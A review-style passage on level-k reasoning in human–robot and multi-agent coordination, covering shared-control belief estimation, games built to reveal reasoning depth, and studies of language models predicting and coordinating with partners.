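The best action under uncertainty may not be the best response to any single type of neighbour. Suppose the robot at the doorway can also creep forward, which earns 2 if the neighbour waits and 0 if it goes. If the robot knew what the neighbour would do, it would never creep, because going earns 4 when the neighbour waits and waiting earns 1 when the neighbour goes. But if the neighbour has a 55% chance of waiting, creeping has an expected payoff of 1.1, which is higher than that of going or waiting. A robot that can only choose between the stored responses Go and Wait cannot creep. In the pursuit study, this restriction seems to have done little harm, since the policy that controlled movements directly did no better.

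In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026), the robot calculates a new action from its whole belief about a person's level. The person and the robot control the same machine at the same time. For example, the person pushes the end of a robotic arm while motors in its joints help move it to a target position. They share a goal, which the robot knows.

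The robot starts with five models of the person. The first ignores the robot, and each later one best-responds to a robot that expects the model before it. After each short interval, the robot simulates how the machine would have moved under each model and compares this with the actual movement. It doesn't need to measure the person's push. For each model j, it adds the new error to a running total:

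total error_j = λ · previous total error_j + new error_j

The forgetting factor λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, old errors count as much as new ones, and with a lower value their weight shrinks over time. The robot then gives each model a probability proportional to exp(−c · total error_j), where c controls how strongly the errors affect the belief. The paper calls this constant β, but it doesn't measure the person's rationality.

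Suppose a person follows model A for ten intervals and then switches to model B, and the wrong model's error is always 0.3 per interval. The robot needs eleven more intervals to favour B with λ = 1, but only three with λ = 0.8. The drawback of forgetting is that when the machine is at rest and all the models predict the same thing, the old errors fade and the probabilities drift back towards equality. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues used λ = 1 in both tests, so they didn't test how well forgetting tracks a person who switches models.

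### Why the average push is enough

The robot chooses the push u that minimises its expected cost over the next interval. In one dimension, the part of this cost that depends on the robot is

Σ p_j · [T · r · u² + P · (d_j + T · u)²]

Here p_j is the probability of model j, and T is the length of the interval. The distance from the target at the end of the interval would be d_j if the person followed model j and the robot did nothing. The constant r is the price of the robot's effort, and P is the price of ending the interval away from the target. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best push directly:

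u = −P · d̄ / (r + P · T), where d̄ = Σ p_j · d_j

The robot therefore needs only the average outcome d̄, which depends on the person's average push. It doesn't have to search through possible actions, but it still has to simulate every model to update its belief.

The formula uses only the average of the person's possible pushes, not their spread. If the person is equally likely to push hard to the left or hard to the right, the robot responds as if they were not pushing at all. This is correct when the cost grows with the square of the distance from the target. It would be wrong at a doorway, where the neighbour will either go or wait, not do something in between. The general method, which minimises the expected cost by search, can handle such cases, but both tests used a quadratic estimate of future costs.

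### Results against both baselines

In the first test, a standard mathematical control problem, the person and the robot had to bring a system to rest. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues compared their method with two rules that used the same belief but relied on stored robot policies.

| How the robot chose its action | Total cost | Robot's effort | Person's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored response to the likeliest model | 187.6 | 182.0 | 64.9 |
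| Average of the stored responses, weighted by probability | 155.1 | 122.0 | 62.5 |
| New action calculated from the whole belief | 112.4 | 25.8 | 67.6 |

The new method's cost was 40.1% lower than the likeliest-model rule's and 27.5% lower than the weighted average's. The weighted average also uses the whole belief, so the second difference comes from calculating a new action. The researchers didn't test a robot that calculated a new action for the likeliest model alone, which would have shown how much considering the other models adds.

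The cost fell mainly because the robot exerted much less effort, while the person exerted 4% to 8% more. This trade-off is reasonable if both kinds of effort matter, but it may be wrong for a robot meant to relieve someone with limited strength.

The comparison used a single starting point, far from those typical in training. The system's four variables nearly always started between −0.9 and 0.9 in training, but their starting values in the comparison ranged from −5.9 to 6.7. The stored policies may therefore have been applied to situations outside their training, like the drones' responses partway through a chase. The new method also depends on a cost estimate learned in training, but it performed better. Its average cost over 50 other starting points was 91.7, with a standard deviation of 53.5. The paper gives no equivalent figures for the other two rules.

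The difference was far larger with the simulated robotic arm. The new method had a cost of 11.1, compared with about 221,000 for the weighted average and 978,000 for the likeliest-model rule. All three eventually brought the arm to its target, but the stored policies applied much larger forces on the way. These costs suggest that the stored policies were poorly suited to the task, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of considering every model.

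The robot's belief was also less accurate with the arm. The simulated person used level 3 in 83% of cases, but the robot's estimate after a minute was only 36%, although it still ranked level 3 first. In the first test, the true figure was 55.7% and the robot's estimate after eight seconds was 55.5%. A rough estimate may be good enough for control if the models lead to similar pushes, just as confusing two high levels did little harm in the game that Guan and colleagues studied.

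The simulated people drew a new level at random every 0.06 seconds in the first test and every 0.1 seconds in the second. This suits a method that responds to the average push, because a person who draws a new level at least ten times a second soon produces something close to that average. A real person would probably reason the same way for longer. The belief might then settle on one model, and responding to the most likely model would be more reasonable.

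### A neighbour unlike any stored model

Neither 2026 study involved real people or physical robots, and both took the neighbour's behaviour from the stored models. The evader was always one of the nine used to train the selectors, and the simulated person always used one of the robot's five models.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, show that a robot that updates its belief by Bayes' rule will eventually predict its neighbour correctly, provided the neighbour keeps to one type and the robot considers that type. The robot may never find out which type it faces, because two types can behave identically from some point on.

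If none of the robot's models matches the neighbour's true type, the result depends on which wrong models it has. An example from Albrecht and colleagues resembles two people trying to pass in a corridor, who succeed only if both step to their own left or both to their own right. The neighbour alternates, starting with left. If the robot has two wrong models, one that always steps right and one that repeats left, right, right, both correctly predict that the neighbour will step right on the second move, so the robot steps right too and they pass. But if the robot's only model alternates starting with right, the robot steps the wrong way every time and always expects the next attempt to work. Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a model that learns from the neighbour's moves.

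In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) measured how much a player lost in card and negotiation games by responding to an inaccurate model of its opponent. When the opponent used a mixture of stored strategies, a player using a method that estimated the mixture lost less than 1% as much as one that assumed the opponent played randomly. When no mixture could represent the opponent, the methods that relied on stored strategies did no better than assuming random play.

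A method that worked out the opponent's strategy without stored models reduced the loss to 2% to 6% of that baseline, but it needed 100 games for every distinct situation in which the opponent might have to choose. A robot meeting a stranger at a doorway has only one encounter, so it has to start with some stored model, even if none fits.

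## Language models as players: whether reasoning depth can be read from actions

Language models now choose actions for agents that work beside people and other machines, so a robot may have a neighbour controlled by one. The robot may also use a language model to predict its neighbours. In both cases, knowing how many steps the model reasons would help, but the model's actions may not reveal this.

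### Different levels, same action

If level-0 agents move at random, level-1 and level-3 neighbours both wait at the doorway, so a robot can't tell them apart however many waits it sees. This is a problem for a planner that tracks levels, because its estimate depends on which level it records for a wait. Zhu and colleagues update an estimate of the neighbour's average level with the level it shows in each round. Suppose the estimate is 1.5 and has the weight of two earlier rounds. If the neighbour waits, the estimate falls to 1.33 if the robot records level 1 and rises to 2 if it records level 3.

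Human choices are ambiguous in the same way. Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate, in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*. A player who always defects may be at level 1, expecting others to pick strategies at random, or at level 2, expecting them always to defect. The player may also be confused or imitating someone. Gill and Rosokha therefore used data on both what 394 students chose and what they expected others to do.

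Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, define the condition a game must meet for actions alone to reveal a player's reasoning level. Let a(0) be the level-0 action and a(k) the best response to a(k − 1). The game can distinguish levels up to K if a(0), a(1), …, a(K) are all different. A game with two actions can therefore distinguish at most two levels.

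Larger games can also fail to reveal reasoning depth. Suppose two players divide ten items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims three, a level-1 player claims the other seven, and a level-2 player claims three, the same as level 0. Zhang and Sarkar point out that an earlier test of language models used a game of this kind.

### The Ring 11–20 game

Zhang and Sarkar designed a game that meets the condition for levels 0 to 9. Five players form a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. A player earns that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-0 player picks the largest number, 20. Players at every higher level expect both neighbours to be one level below them.

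| Level | Expected choice of both neighbours | Best choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 17 + 10 = 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 14 + 10 = 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 11 + 10 = 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 |

At level 4, subtracting 3 again would give 8, which earns only 18 with the bonus, while picking 20 earns 20 and picking 18 earns 21. The sequence therefore continues with 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and returns to 20 at level 10.

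Because the ten values are distinct, each choice corresponds to one level. Simple extrapolation fails because the sequence sometimes jumps upward. A model that continued the pattern of the first few steps by subtracting 3 each time would pick 8, 5 and 2 at levels 4 to 6, but none of these numbers is in the sequence. Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three well-known games, but in those the choice changes by a constant amount from each level to the next, with one exception at level 10, so a model could find the answer by arithmetic without simulating anyone's reasoning.

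Even in the ring, a player could pick 17 by luck. A level may also overstate how much a player reasoned, since *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (2024) proves that a level-k player takes at most k steps.

### Four models against ten levels of opponent

Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models on the ring and the three adapted games:

- **Modified 11–20 game.** Each player picks a number from 50 to 70 and earns it, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent or 8 for being exactly 1 below.
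- **All-pay auction.** Players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids. A tie splits the prize.
- **Nash demand game.** Players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands exceed 20, only the smaller one pays out, at 80%.

The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, and the correct answer was always the action one level above the opponent's. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions, and the prompt never mentioned levels. The researchers generated the past actions with the softmax rule, using β values of 1, 3 and 10 on rescaled payoffs.

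The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with a description and then with past actions at β = 10. Each percentage is based on about 200 trials.

| Game | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek v4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 91.0 / 90.5 | 88.5 / 90.0 | 89.5 / 80.5 |
| All-pay auction | 54.0 / 14.0 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 91.0 / 18.0 |
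| Nash demand | 49.0 / 2.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 86.5 / 0.5 |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1 / 61.1 | 86.0 / 64.4 | 71.1 / 65.6 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

### Taking the wrong number of steps

When given a description, three of the models usually reached the right depth, even at levels far beyond those people show in experiments. To explain the failures, Zhang and Sarkar examined the reasoning each model wrote before acting. They found that the errors came from taking the wrong number of steps. The individual best responses were almost always correct, and the final action usually matched the stated prediction.

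Sonnet shows this most clearly. It was exactly right only about half the time, but within one level in 91% to 100% of trials. In the modified 11–20 game, for example, a level-5 opponent picks 60, so the right answer is 58. A model that stops one step early predicts 62 and picks 60.

Sonnet fell short only when the correct answer was above level 4, which is also where the prompts changed from everyday descriptions, such as "a moderately sophisticated thinker", to numbered levels. The cause may be a limit on its reasoning depth or the change in wording, and Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. They also relied on a single language model to extract the predictions from the written reasoning.

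### Replying to an imperfect opponent

When the models were given an opponent's past actions instead of a description, their accuracy fell sharply in the auction and the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's depth than at following a stated one. However, the payoffs they report suggest that much of the drop comes from how accuracy was scored.

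The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was the best response to an opponent who plays the same action every time, but the opponents in the records varied their actions, even at β = 10. In the auction, a level-6 opponent bids 6 about 63% of the time, 7 about 23% and more than 7 about 13%. Bidding 7, which the researchers counted as correct, earns 2.1 on average, but bidding 8 earns 3.0. Against every opponent from level 1 to level 8, the best bid is one higher than the bid they counted as correct.

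A player who always made the best bid against these odds would be right in 10% of trials but within one level in 90%. The four models were right in 10% to 18% of trials and within one level in 78% to 90%.

The gap is wider in the Nash demand game. A level-5 opponent demands 15 about half the time and usually demands less the rest of the time. The "correct" demand of 14 earns 5.5 on average. A demand of 12 earns 8.4 but counts as two levels too deep. In the modified 11–20 game, the models chose 70 against a level-9 opponent in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 choice. But 70 is guaranteed to earn 70, while the "correct" choice of 50 earns about 68.

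This doesn't explain the results in the ring, where the models gave the "correct" answer more often than a player making the best replies would. They must sometimes have treated the opponent's most common action as certain.

In the modified 11–20 game, a model can usually succeed by finding the opponent's most common number and subtracting 2, so high scores don't show that it inferred the opponent's level either.

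Zhang and Sarkar also found that models were more accurate when their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about them. Qwen's accuracy, for instance, was 30% with such statements and 12% without. But Sonnet, the most accurate model overall in this condition, made them in only 6% of trials, so the statements may have been more common in the easier games.

### From whole numbers to movement

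Physical actions such as speed are continuous, which makes Zhang and Sarkar's condition easy to meet but less useful. In the earlier example of two robots approaching a doorway, each robot's best speed is 1 minus half the other's. If a level-0 robot moves at a speed of 1, levels 1 to 4 move at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875. Every level has its own speed, but the difference between successive levels halves each time. If speeds vary from one approach to the next with a standard deviation of 0.1, an observer needs two approaches to tell level 1 from level 2 with 95% accuracy, and 28 to tell level 3 from level 4.

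To infer the other robot's reasoning depth, the observer also has to know its payoffs. A level-1 robot that prefers a speed of 1.25 will move at 0.75, just like a level-2 robot that prefers a speed of 1. Zhang and Sarkar gave their models the payoffs in the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about inferring depth when the payoffs are unknown.

A player's reasoning depth can also depend on who they think their opponent is. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) found that people choose lower numbers in a guessing game against language models than against other people, mostly because more of them choose 0. Those who chose 0 cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate. A level measured in games between people may therefore be wrong when one player is a language model.

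Language models can misjudge people as well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment in which leading models guessed about 18 and people guessed about 37. If the target was two thirds of the average, the models guessed well below the winning number.

Teo's own tests used the Qwen 2.5 family in a ten-round game where players contribute to a shared pot. People contribute less over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed steady or rose, with no drop in the final round. Teo concludes that these models don't change their level of reasoning during a game. This may not hold for other models, since Teo also cites a study in which 25 models stopped cooperating in the last round.

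### Partners one level apart

A robot may not need to know its neighbour's exact level of reasoning to coordinate with it. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents choose A or B for 15 rounds. Both earned 5 points if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A level-0 agent expects its partner to repeat A, so it switches to B. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. When the agents remembered only the last round, pairs one level apart earned the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs earned 0. Level-0 and level-2 agents act alike here, but this does no harm because the same reply works for both.

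The pattern held in spatial tasks. On a small grid where two agents had up to 30 steps to get past each other, pairs one level apart finished in about 6 steps, while the others took 23 to 30 on average. In the cooking game Overcooked, pairs one level apart averaged 44 to 51 steps, and the others averaged 84 to 100.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that predicts its partner's next action at each of the three levels, counts the errors, and responds to the level with the fewest. It scored at least 70 points with every fixed partner. But two of these agents paired together scored 0, because each kept adapting to the other in the same way. A version that picked a level at random, favouring those with fewer errors, scored 68 with a copy of itself.

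Levels mattered less when the agents had three options and made more random choices. In that case, some pairs one level apart did worse than pairs that were not one level apart. A crowded lobby, where people have many ways to pass and act unpredictably, may be closer to this case than to the first.

### When predicting a partner makes things worse

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as predictors on 1,000 simulated household tasks. One copy of a model controlled a robot and another controlled a simulated human. The two could not discuss their plans. The researchers varied whether the agents could see their partner's actions, whether they shared what they knew about objects when in the same room, and whether they had to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own.

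Having to predict lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons across four models. DeepSeek V3.2's rate fell from 82.3% to 75.2% when the agents had no shared information, and from 82.4% to 80.0% when they had both kinds. Seeing the partner's current activity was more useful, reducing DeepSeek's share of unnecessary actions from 38% to 28%.

Even when two Llama models knew where everything was, they correctly predicted the type of their partner's next action less than half the time. Some of their correct answers only described what the partner was already doing. For example, an agent that sees its partner walking can answer "navigate". When the researchers stopped giving credit for such answers, accuracy fell by about a third.

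Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents committed too early to their predictions and left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them. A planner that kept a probability for each possible action could hedge against such mistakes, but these agents had to name a single action. The instruction to predict also lengthened the prompts and added a list of the partner's possible actions, so prediction may not explain the whole drop.

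### Turning a belief into action

A correct prediction also has to change what the agent does. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) combines a language-model planner with an explicit belief about the partner's current task, such as chopping or washing up. After the partner acts, the agent updates this belief by comparing the partner's actions with what its own controller would do if it had each task. If the belief has been stable and confident but the partner's latest actions are improbable under it, the agent interrupts its own task and asks the language model for a new plan.

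In an open kitchen, this agent correctly identified the partner's task 79% of the time, and an earlier language-model agent 78%. But the earlier agent, despite identifying the partner's task, continued with or chose an unsuitable task of its own at 41% of decision points, compared with 20% for the new agent.

Goel and colleagues separately tested the two uses of the belief, including it in the language model's prompt and using it to trigger new plans. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the average reward was 1,080 without the belief, 1,190 with the prompt alone, 1,405 with the trigger alone, and 1,533 with both. The rewards varied widely between runs, and the full version was not the best in every setting. Replanning every ten steps earned about as much with these partners, but it took 43 new plans per game instead of 2.

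Agents trained by reinforcement learning still earned more in most settings, which Goel and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in the language model's planning. The partners were also trained agents, so the study doesn't show how well the method would detect a person's change of plan. A person might carry out a task differently from the agent's own controller, and the agent could mistake that difference for a new task.
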